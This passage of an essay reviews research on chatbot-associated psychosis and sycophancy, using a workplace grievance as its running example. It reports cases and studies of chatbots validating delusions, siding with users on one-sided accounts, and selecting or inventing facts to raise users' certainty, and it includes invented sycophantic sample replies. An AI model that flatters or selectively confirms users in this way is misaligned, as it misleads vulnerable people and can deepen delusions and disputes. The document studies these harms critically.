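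A chatbot's lack of belief matters less if it is only sustaining the delusion. The Swiss patient's helper did not need to believe in the mafia plot to keep the case going. The lack of belief matters more if we treat the chatbot as the dominant partner. In a human couple, the dominant partner usually holds to the belief, whereas chatbots, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, reverse their position too readily when a user objects. A user who dislikes the answers can also change the instructions or start a new conversation.

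In many cases, then, the user is the primary and the chatbot takes the place of the secondary. Most research on separation is about whether the secondary recovers, so we can learn little from it about a user in this position. Taking away the chatbot would be like taking away the primary's only follower, and the primary twin stayed psychotic after losing hers. We should probably not expect an established delusion to disappear because the person stops using ChatGPT. Stopping might help more if the person got important parts of the belief from the chatbot.

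Mentjox and colleagues found that in human pairs, too, it could be difficult to tell who had influenced whom, because each partner influenced the other and they sometimes exchanged roles. They criticised the American diagnostic criteria of the time for ignoring this. Their version of *folie à deux*, in which influence runs both ways, fits chatbots better than the original, because a chatbot that takes its premise from the user can still add names, explanations and next steps that the user had not thought of.

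A chatbot is also available at any hour and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely, whereas even a devoted spouse has to sleep and has needs the other must consider. Dohnány and colleagues worry that company without the risk of rejection will draw socially anxious people away from human contact, leaving them fewer chances to test their beliefs. But chatbot users need not be as isolated as many couples with *folie à deux*. Some have families who notice a change in them and take them to hospital.

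### What clinicians have recorded

In the largest clinical study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They also searched for likely misspellings, which they got from ChatGPT. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 and contained more than ten million notes, according to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026). The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two of the researchers independently read every note.

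The notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of these patients had delusions that seemed to have worsened. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders, some of whom chatbots had helped to count calories. Smaller numbers had mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessions. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

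Neither 38 out of 54,000 nor 38 out of 126 is a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so many cases could be missing, and they were more likely to mention a chatbot in a note if something had gone wrong. The number of notes rose over time, but Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among staff. He named grandiose delusions and paranoia as examples of what chatbots might consolidate. The study includes no count of how many of the 11 patients felt persecuted, and no information on whether any of them was pursuing a complaint.

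Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional in California with no history of psychosis. She had depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had gone without sleep for 36 hours on call. She began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. At first its replies included warnings that it could not replace him. Over another sleepless night she pressed it for more, and it produced a list of his online traces, described emerging "digital resurrection tools" and wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

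Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication. Her own psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became deluded again. By then she was using a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. She now also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

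Sleep loss and stimulants preceded both episodes, but strong encouragement from a chatbot preceded only the first. This suggests that she could become psychotic without the encouragement, although the first episode may have made a second one easier to trigger. The first delusion developed over a few days at most, whereas secondaries in human cases had typically lived with the primary's psychosis for months or years. Either a chatbot can bring on a delusion far faster than a spouse can, or sleeplessness and medication were largely responsible. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who did not treat her, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

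A Danish student in his twenties had fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, but he was finishing a master's thesis while close relatives were seriously ill. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported him. He and his psychiatrists both think ChatGPT helped cause his illness, and the case for causation is stronger than in the Californian example. However, he kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and his symptoms began to ease while it was still confirming his ideas.

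*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a third case, in which drugs played a large part. The clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause of the psychosis. They thought it had also affected how the patient engaged with treatment.

None of these patients was pressing a claim against a court or an employer. This is consistent with *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), which finds that the delusions in reported cases are more often grandiose than persecutory. The recurring themes are spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and mutual love between the user and the chatbot. In human *folie à deux*, by contrast, persecution is the most common theme.

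The difference may arise because chatbots' flattery encourages grandiosity more than suspicion, or because suspicious people distrust the chatbot itself, as the Californian patient eventually did. It could also partly reflect which cases reach psychiatrists. A man who announces that he has been chosen to save Europe alarms his family within weeks, while a man who is suing his employer with a chatbot's help may look like any other angry litigant and never see a psychiatrist. If so, clinical reports under-represent the people most relevant to grievance. In any case, we can't use these reports to estimate how often a chatbot makes a complaint querulous.

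### Content or cause

On a rival view, technology supplies the content of a delusion, but the illness has another cause. People with psychosis have long believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, and a patient who once would have heard them in a news broadcast may now find them in ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues cite evidence that technological themes have become common in delusions, and they acknowledge that the coverage of chatbots might be partly a moral panic.

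Because so many people use chatbots, coincidence is a more plausible explanation for the reported cases. Au Yeung and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, and some people in any group of that size would be psychotic or manic in a given week. Dramatic cases are also the most likely to reach a journalist or a medical journal, and nobody has counted the heavy users who came to no harm.

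Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot replies to its user. From the Californian patient's chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had played "a facilitating or mediating role" in her first delusions, beyond being their subject. The rival view explains why someone might have a delusion involving a chatbot, but not why supportive replies would have no effect on it. At present, the truth seems most likely to lie between these positions. Some people who would have fallen ill anyway may become more certain, or stay ill longer, because a chatbot agrees with them. The Danish record study mostly found this kind of worsening, but its design couldn't establish cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. Arnone and colleagues had much the same difficulty establishing cause in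 human secondaries, even after more than a century of case reports.

The dispute affects what doctors should call the condition. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis" to the popular "AI psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Au Yeung and colleagues also use the longer term, because it implies only an association. They consider whether the condition should be a separate diagnosis, which could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition, and put pressure on AI companies. They also think there may be something new in a chatbot building a delusion with the user.

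A new diagnosis for psychosis linked to chatbot use may be unnecessary. Psychiatrists already record stresses that bring on or prolong an illness, and could record chatbot use among them. Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may fit many of the cases. A new label could also stigmatise people, and some might begin to interpret their own experiences through it. It could draw attention away from problems that are not psychotic, such as repeated requests for reassurance in obsessive–compulsive disorder.

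That last objection also applies to grievance, because a litigant with an overvalued idea would fall outside a diagnosis of psychosis no matter how much a chatbot had encouraged him. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the diagnostic question open and recommend that psychiatrists take a "technological history" in the meantime. Psychiatrists would ask which systems a patient uses and for how long, whether the replies have influenced important beliefs or decisions, and whether the patient will share the transcripts.

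## How assistants take the user's side in a dispute

An assistant has only what the user types. When the insurance employee asks whether her manager passed her over in retaliation, the assistant can't question him, as a complaints officer could, and it hasn't met him, as a friend might have. Her account can mislead even if she doesn't lie. She may not know how much experience the successful candidate had, and she may not think to mention two deadlines she missed in the spring.

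Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, drawn from a random sample of a million chats in March and April 2026. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%), which some did by supplying a lot of one-sided detail.

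Like the assistant, the grader had only the user's side, so it could detect unwarranted confidence but not a wrong verdict. Rates were notably high only for spirituality and relationships, not for career advice, which would include a question about a promotion. These figures may therefore overstate the problem for a workplace grievance. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate in relationship chats.

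### From sympathy to advice

When an employee says her manager passed her over, an assistant can move from "that sounds painful" to "they treated you unfairly" to "you should file a complaint" within one reply. Each step needs more evidence than the last, even though it sounds like a natural continuation. The employee's own account is enough to justify sympathy. The assistant would have to know why the manager chose someone else before calling her treatment unfair. It would also need some idea of how complaining could hurt her and what it could achieve before recommending a complaint.

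*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, measured some of these steps separately. On open-ended advice questions, eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Most human replies (60%) also accepted the user's framing, but the models did so more often (90%). The human answers came from Reddit users and advice columnists, who may be brisker than a friend.

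Sympathy alone should probably not count against an assistant. *FIGS* (2026), a rival test, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth towards sycophancy. In one comparison in *FIGS*, ELEPHANT's validation score flagged both replies, and only its framing score distinguished them. Replies written to score low on every ELEPHANT measure did so, but most failed *FIGS*'s check for appropriate validation.

An assistant's endorsement of the user can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026), describing later work by the same group, reports that models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

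Assistants can also give advice that assumes some reading of a situation without openly endorsing it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 ambiguous situations, including one in which a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings. Only nine of the 72 replies left the matter open. In the workplace cases, only three of 18 replies developed the user's suspicion into a fuller story, but all 18 gave advice that presupposed some reading of the situation. Models also adopted the narrator's framing more often in first-person accounts (36%) than in third-person ones (19%). The study is small, one researcher coded the replies, and the models date from March 2025.

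Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, found a different kind of tilt in eight models' replies to 604 ambiguous social episodes. Most explanations of the event were neutral and tentative, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones, 30% to 18%. Interpretations of the narrator leaned the other way, with 18% positive and 10% negative. From replies with this tilt, the employee would hear that something bad may well be going on at work and that she is probably not the reason. The replies also became more certain when a scripted user kept asking without supplying new evidence.

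### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models side with users and how this affects people. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

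The researchers used three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general advice questions, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

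Overall, Cheng and colleagues conclude that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. They don't say whether this means 49 percentage points, but it probably does, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by construction, so any disagreement with Reddit counted as siding with the user. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models also had to give a bare verdict on those posts, so they could not ask a question or say that it depended. For the other two sets, the main rate counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. On the advice questions, the median model gave only 885 such replies out of 3,027, so an assistant that usually takes neither side could still have a high endorsement rate. The researchers report the same pattern when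 they count the remaining replies in other ways.

A model might also disagree with Reddit users because they were too harsh. Klem and Peters (2026) avoid this problem in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* by presenting 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counting how often a model clears both people of blame. In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she asks about going out for a "much-needed" night with her coworkers. The model told each of them that they were not in the wrong.

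DeepSeek's model cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs when the researchers used its developer interface, but in 43% when they used the consumer app. Across the four companies' models, though, the apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces. A person who heard only one of the two dinner stories might well clear its teller too. That doesn't excuse the model, but it suggests that much of the problem comes from judging a dispute on one person's account.

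How much an assistant should agree also depends on what the user wants from it. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, sometimes all at once. The employee, for example, might want help editing her email and also get the assistant's judgment of her manager.

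### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

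Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing something about themselves.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.07 points (62% higher) | −1.34 points (28% lower) |
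| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 points (43% higher) | −1.04 points (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one and have already formed a view. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in willingness to repair ran from 0.22 to 0.75 points, so an effect is likely but could be small. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, 75% contained an apology or admission of fault after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

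As a possible mechanism, Cheng and colleagues point out that the agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often and contained less about that person's point of view. For someone with a grievance against a manager, this omission could matter as much as the agreement, because nothing in the conversation would prompt her to wonder what the manager might say.

Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more than they trusted those of the disapproving chatbot, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair". These preferences may help explain why training produces chatbots that agree with users.

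People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) placed a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This follow-up used much the same set-up as the original live chat. The agreeing chatbot had instructions not to suggest any action unless the user asked, so the study provides little evidence about how chatbots go from endorsing a user's view to giving advice.

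The main weakness of the *Science* experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot. The 10% is therefore the difference between people whom a chatbot supported and people whom a chatbot criticised, and some of it may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

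### Agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking a side. A second pass through the model removed any remaining validation of the user. Some of the paper's five main studies also included a challenging assistant, which questioned the user's reasoning.

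The most relevant result for grievance comes from an additional study of 1,099 people, reported in a footnote. Compared with a neutral conversation, discussing a conflict once with the agreeing assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or make them less likely to take that person's perspective. This gives some support to the idea that criticism accounts for part of the effect in *Science*. However, the two projects measured different things, and someone could feel less need to apologise to a friend without blaming them more.

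The largest of the five studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Apart from a control group, each person had 12 conversations about personal problems with an assistant that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral. People whose assistant agreed with them felt more certain of their views than those whose assistant challenged them, but not significantly more than those whose assistant stayed neutral. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, but they reported stronger intentions to act on the advice.

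The clearer effects were on how participants saw other people. By the end, users of the agreeing assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the agreeing assistant expected a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them, and felt they had already discussed the matter enough.

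These effects are small, but friends and family can help keep a complaint in proportion. If the employee feels she has talked the promotion through with ChatGPT, she may never raise it with the colleague who would tell her to let it go.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who says that people feel justified in distancing themselves from friends who try to help, because ChatGPT keeps telling them that those friends are the problem. This is one person's impression of others. Noshin and colleagues also found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often seek out affirming replies for emotional support, so making an assistant less affirming with everyone could hurt some users.

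### Five levels of validation

Yu and Rau (2026) propose a graded scale of sycophancy in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, while most of these studies treat an assistant as either sycophantic or not. The table applies the scale to invented replies to the employee's first question, whether the manager is retaliating.

| Level | Stance towards the user's view | Possible reply to the employee |
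|---|---|---|
| 0. Critical | Questions or criticises it | "Losing a promotion six weeks after a complaint doesn't show retaliation. The other candidate may simply have been better." |
| 1. Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it | "Retaliation is one possible reason, and experience or budget are others. Who got the post?" |
| 2. Affirmative | Supports it to a limited, appropriate extent | "I can see why the timing worries you, and this must hurt. It doesn't settle the question, though. You could ask for the reasons." |
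| 3. Sycophantic | Sides with it and reinforces it | "You're right to be suspicious. You spoke up, and he made you pay for it." |
| 4. Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it fully and glorifies the user | "You had the courage to stand up for everyone, and they are punishing your integrity." |

About 1,000 people rated prepared replies at each level. Perceived sycophancy rose most sharply between levels 2 and 3, roughly where validation turns into endorsement. Trust and perceived competence were highest at the neutral or affirmative level and fell at levels 3 and 4, especially in work conflicts.

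This seems to contradict the finding in *Science* that people trust the agreeing chatbot more, but that study compared it with a critical chatbot, which Yu and Rau's participants also trusted less than the middle levels. Yu and Rau's result is harder to reconcile with another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, in which 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. They mostly said it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those participants were discussing their own problems, whereas Yu and Rau's were reading about prepared conflicts, and flattery is probably easier to spot when it is meant for someone else.

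Yu and Rau also had ten 2026 models reply to 20 real conflicts. The models were less sycophantic about work conflicts than personal ones, which fits Anthropic's figures. However, some validated users in disputes over tasks, particularly when the user described the other party as unreasonable. Someone with a grievance against a manager would usually describe the manager as unreasonable.

The scale measures how far a reply supports the user, not whether that support is justified. If the employee pasted in an email from her manager threatening to make her regret complaining, much of the level 3 reply would be accurate and the level 0 reply would be badly wrong. The scale also doesn't measure what the assistant does for her. A dry, competent draft of a formal accusation might score low for sycophancy but escalate the dispute more than praise would.

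### From one quarrel to a fixed grievance

None of these experiments set out to study people with a persistent grievance. The participants were ordinary American adults, and for the live chat Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes quarrels, such as having excluded someone. They measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not follow participants to see whether they apologised. A half-point drop in willingness to make amends is also much less serious than spending one's savings on lawsuits.

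The participants were also mostly people who might owe someone an apology, whereas the employee thinks someone owes her one. The experiments suggest that an assistant's agreement makes people less willing to concede. The null result on blame gives some reason to doubt that it also makes them demand more from others.

Still, small effects could matter for someone already committed to a grievance, because she might consult an assistant before every decision. Suppose a complainant has ten separate chances to settle and a 20% likelihood of taking each one, which gives her about an 11% chance of never settling. If an agreeing assistant cut the likelihood each time by a tenth, to 18%, that chance would rise to about 14%. These numbers are hypothetical, and willingness on a seven-point scale doesn't translate directly into a probability of settling. But across many complainants, an effect too small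 to notice in any one conversation could produce a fair number of extra lawsuits.

On the other hand, a person who is already certain has little room to become more so, and in one trial, three weeks of agreement did not make ordinary users steadily more certain. But participants picked a topic from a list of 16 at each session, and the software cleared the chat history every time, so the trial doesn't test what happens when someone keeps returning to the same quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI were not more susceptible, but these are ordinary traits, unlike a fixed sense of injustice.

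Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on people with an entrenched grievance. Assigning them to a chatbot that always agrees would be hard to justify ethically. A trial could instead offer some of them a more neutral assistant than the one they already use, and compare how many in each group settle their disputes.

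## How repeated agreement builds certainty

The experiments with real quarrels mostly measured the effects of one or a few agreeable conversations. But when an employee asks about her manager's motives every day for three months, each answer affects what she asks next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this loop mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They found that even a perfectly rational person could become almost certain of something false, because the chatbot selects what to tell her based on what she already thinks.

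### A rational user and a flattering bot

The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether the manager retaliated or not. The user starts out undecided, at 50%. She and the bot then go through a series of rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she thinks retaliation is 70% likely, she voices that suspicion in 70% of rounds.
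2. The bot draws two facts that bear on the question. The user can't see them.
3. The bot tells her about one of them.
4. She updates her belief and starts the next round with it.

She updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this fact if he retaliated ÷ chance of this fact if he did not)

The bot's replies are either impartial or sycophantic. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, even if the bot has to make it up. The sycophancy rate, written π, is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. The bot's design favours neither answer, so if the user says that her manager was probably fair, a sycophantic reply supports that instead.

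Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. The threshold represents the point at which someone might act dangerously on the belief.

### Twelve facts

Suppose the manager did not retaliate, and the other candidate simply had more experience. Some facts will still look like retaliation, such as a cold email or a meeting that went ahead without her. Under the paper's settings, 2/5 of facts look like retaliation when there was none, and 3/5 do when there was. Each fact that looks like retaliation therefore multiplies her odds that it happened by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each fact that points the other way divides them by 1.5.

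One such fact raises her confidence only from 50% to 60%. But each such fact multiplies her odds by 1.5, so once she has heard 12 more facts for retaliation than against it, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure.

With an impartial bot, only 40% of the facts she heard would support her suspicion, so over time she would tend towards the truth, and she would have less than a 1% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in retaliation. Now suppose the bot never invents anything but always picks the fact that best fits her suspicion. It will fail to find a supporting fact only if both facts point the other way, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. She therefore hears a supporting fact in the other 64%, gains about 28 net supporting facts per 100 rounds, and passes 99% confidence after 43 rounds on average.

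This calculation assumes that she voices the same suspicion every time. In the model, an undecided user voices the opposite view half the time, and the bot then picks facts in the manager's favour. At 50% confidence the two effects cancel out, and she hears facts supporting her suspicion in 40% of rounds, as she would from an impartial bot. She hears them in most rounds only once she is more than about 71% sure.

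Her chance of becoming certain therefore depends heavily on her starting point. With a truthful bot that flatters in every reply, and no limit on the number of rounds, a user who starts at 50% has about a 15% chance of ending up certain of retaliation. If she starts at 69%, only two supporting facts ahead, the chance is about 42%. With an impartial bot, the chance from the same 69% start is about 2%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical follow-up to the model, also finds a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens what the user already believed.

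Someone with a grievance usually starts out well above 50% confident. Querulous people also rarely devote half their letters to the other side's case, so assuming constant suspicion may describe them more accurately than the paper's own version does.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0% to 100%. They varied whether the bot could invent facts and whether the user knew it might flatter her.

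| Bot | User | False certainty, compared with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unaware of flattery | More common at every rate from 10% up, and reached in half of conversations at 100% |
| Truthful but selective | Unaware of flattery | Less common than with the inventing bot, but still raised from 10% up |
| May invent facts | Knows the bot may flatter | Much less common, but raised at rates from 10% to 50% |
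| Truthful but selective | Knows the bot may flatter | Also much less common, but raised from 20% up |

The figure in the first row is one half because the replies of a bot that always flatters, and can invent what it needs, don't depend on the facts. The user becomes certain of whichever opinion she voiced first, and that opinion is false half the time. In most conversations with high rates of flattery, the user quickly became sure of either the truth or the falsehood.

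To check that the inventions alone were not responsible, the researchers also tested a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate above zero, unaware users became falsely certain less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one. A random invention may move the user toward a false belief, but her next message doesn't make another invention supporting that belief more likely.

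The researchers chose these settings somewhat arbitrarily, and they report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. They cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for π in real systems. That estimate comes from tests on mathematical and medical questions, so it may be a poor guide to how an assistant discusses a manager.

### Accurate citations can mislead

The truthful bot is the most relevant version for legal disputes. Chandra and colleagues intend it to represent a chatbot that looks up real documents and cites them, but is still rewarded in training for pleasing the user. Suppose the employee asks for cases in which a court inferred retaliation from timing, and the assistant finds six. She checks them all and finds that every case exists and every quotation is correct. But if the assistant left out 20 cases in which courts held that timing alone was not enough, she has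 learned much less about her prospects than she thinks.

Checking the citations could make her more overconfident, because she would have good reason to trust each one and might then trust the selection too. A lawyer would normally tell her about the cases that went against people in her position. If she has no lawyer, she may first read them in her employer's reply, after she has filed. This is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have tested it on people preparing a real claim. But it suggests that an assistant could leave litigants badly overconfident even if it stopped inventing cases.

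The model also treats every fact as new and independent. A real complaint often rests on a few incidents that the person goes over many times. An ideal reasoner would count the cold email once, but someone who discusses it with an assistant on ten evenings, and gets a slightly different account of why it is suspicious each time, may feel that she has ten pieces of evidence.

### Allowing for flattery

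A user who knows that the bot is selecting facts can partly correct for it. In the retaliation example, a truthful bot that always favours her suspicion would find a supporting fact in 64% of rounds if the manager was innocent and 84% if he was guilty. A supporting fact should therefore multiply her odds that he is guilty by only 84 ÷ 64, or about 1.3. A fact in the manager's favour should count for more, because the bot produces one only when it has nothing else. This happens in 36% of rounds if he is innocent and 16% if he is guilty, so such a fact should divide her odds by 2.25. If she made these corrections, her beliefs would tend towards the truth even though the bot always favoured her suspicion.

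In practice, a user wouldn't know how often the bot flatters, and the informed user in the paper's simulations has to estimate this from its replies. If the bot that invents facts flatters nearly all the time, she notices that its replies track her opinions and stops relying on it. If it flatters at a moderate rate, she concludes that it is sometimes informative, and it occasionally misleads her. Selective truths are harder to detect than inventions, and the informed user was more vulnerable to the bot that states only truths than to the one that invents facts.

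Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by choosing what to investigate and present, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. They also cite two men whose delusional spirals made the news. Both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them but carried on.

### Whether people behave like the model

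Since even an ideal reasoner can spiral, Chandra and colleagues regard their model as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is probably too strong, because the model's ideal user accepts every fact at full weight and has no other source of information. Real people are often slower to change their minds, and they can ask a colleague.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In this kind of task, most people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their current guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers.

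| Source of the next example | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chatbot told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The examples all fitted the true rule, so the chatbot misled people only by which examples it chose. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule and so can't help tell them apart. The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

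The 5.4-point rise is small. A bigger difference is that random examples greatly reduced people's confidence in their wrong guesses, while the chatbot's examples did not. The corresponding harm to a complainant would be never hearing the fact that would have made her stop. A five-minute number puzzle is very different from a lost promotion, though, and Batista and Griffiths say they don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about.

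A larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found the opposite of a spiral. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or decided straight away. The AI was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would drive participants apart.

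The 62% is close to the 64% of supporting facts in the retaliation example, but these people moved the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, so they still learn something from the rest. When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations favoured the user and the convergence almost disappeared, though people still didn't become more extreme than those who had no chat. Less frequent AI users also converged less, as expected if allowing for flattery takes practice. However, under the model, users who correct for flattery should give opposing points more weight than supporting ones, and these users did not seem to.

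This is good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic chatbot makes any user more extreme. It is less informative about grievances, because each participant discussed each decision once, started with a mild leaning, and had no reason to be angry with anyone. The model predicts trouble mainly for people who return to the same question dozens of times and are already fairly sure of the answer.

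Flattery may matter less than the choice of arguments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the AI's agreement or flattery. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far. The AI's position shifted people's opinions, but the researchers found no association between opinion change and the AI's sycophantic manner, which mainly affected how people experienced the conversation. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, though, so there were few others to compare them with.

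If this is right, an assistant could stop giving compliments and still make a complainant more certain by mentioning some things and not others. A warm assistant that brought up the manager's side might do no harm.

### When the bot changes too

The model keeps the sycophancy rate constant, but real assistants may behave differently on the thirtieth day than on the first. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by a researcher named Gallacher in which the bot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which makes spirals develop faster.

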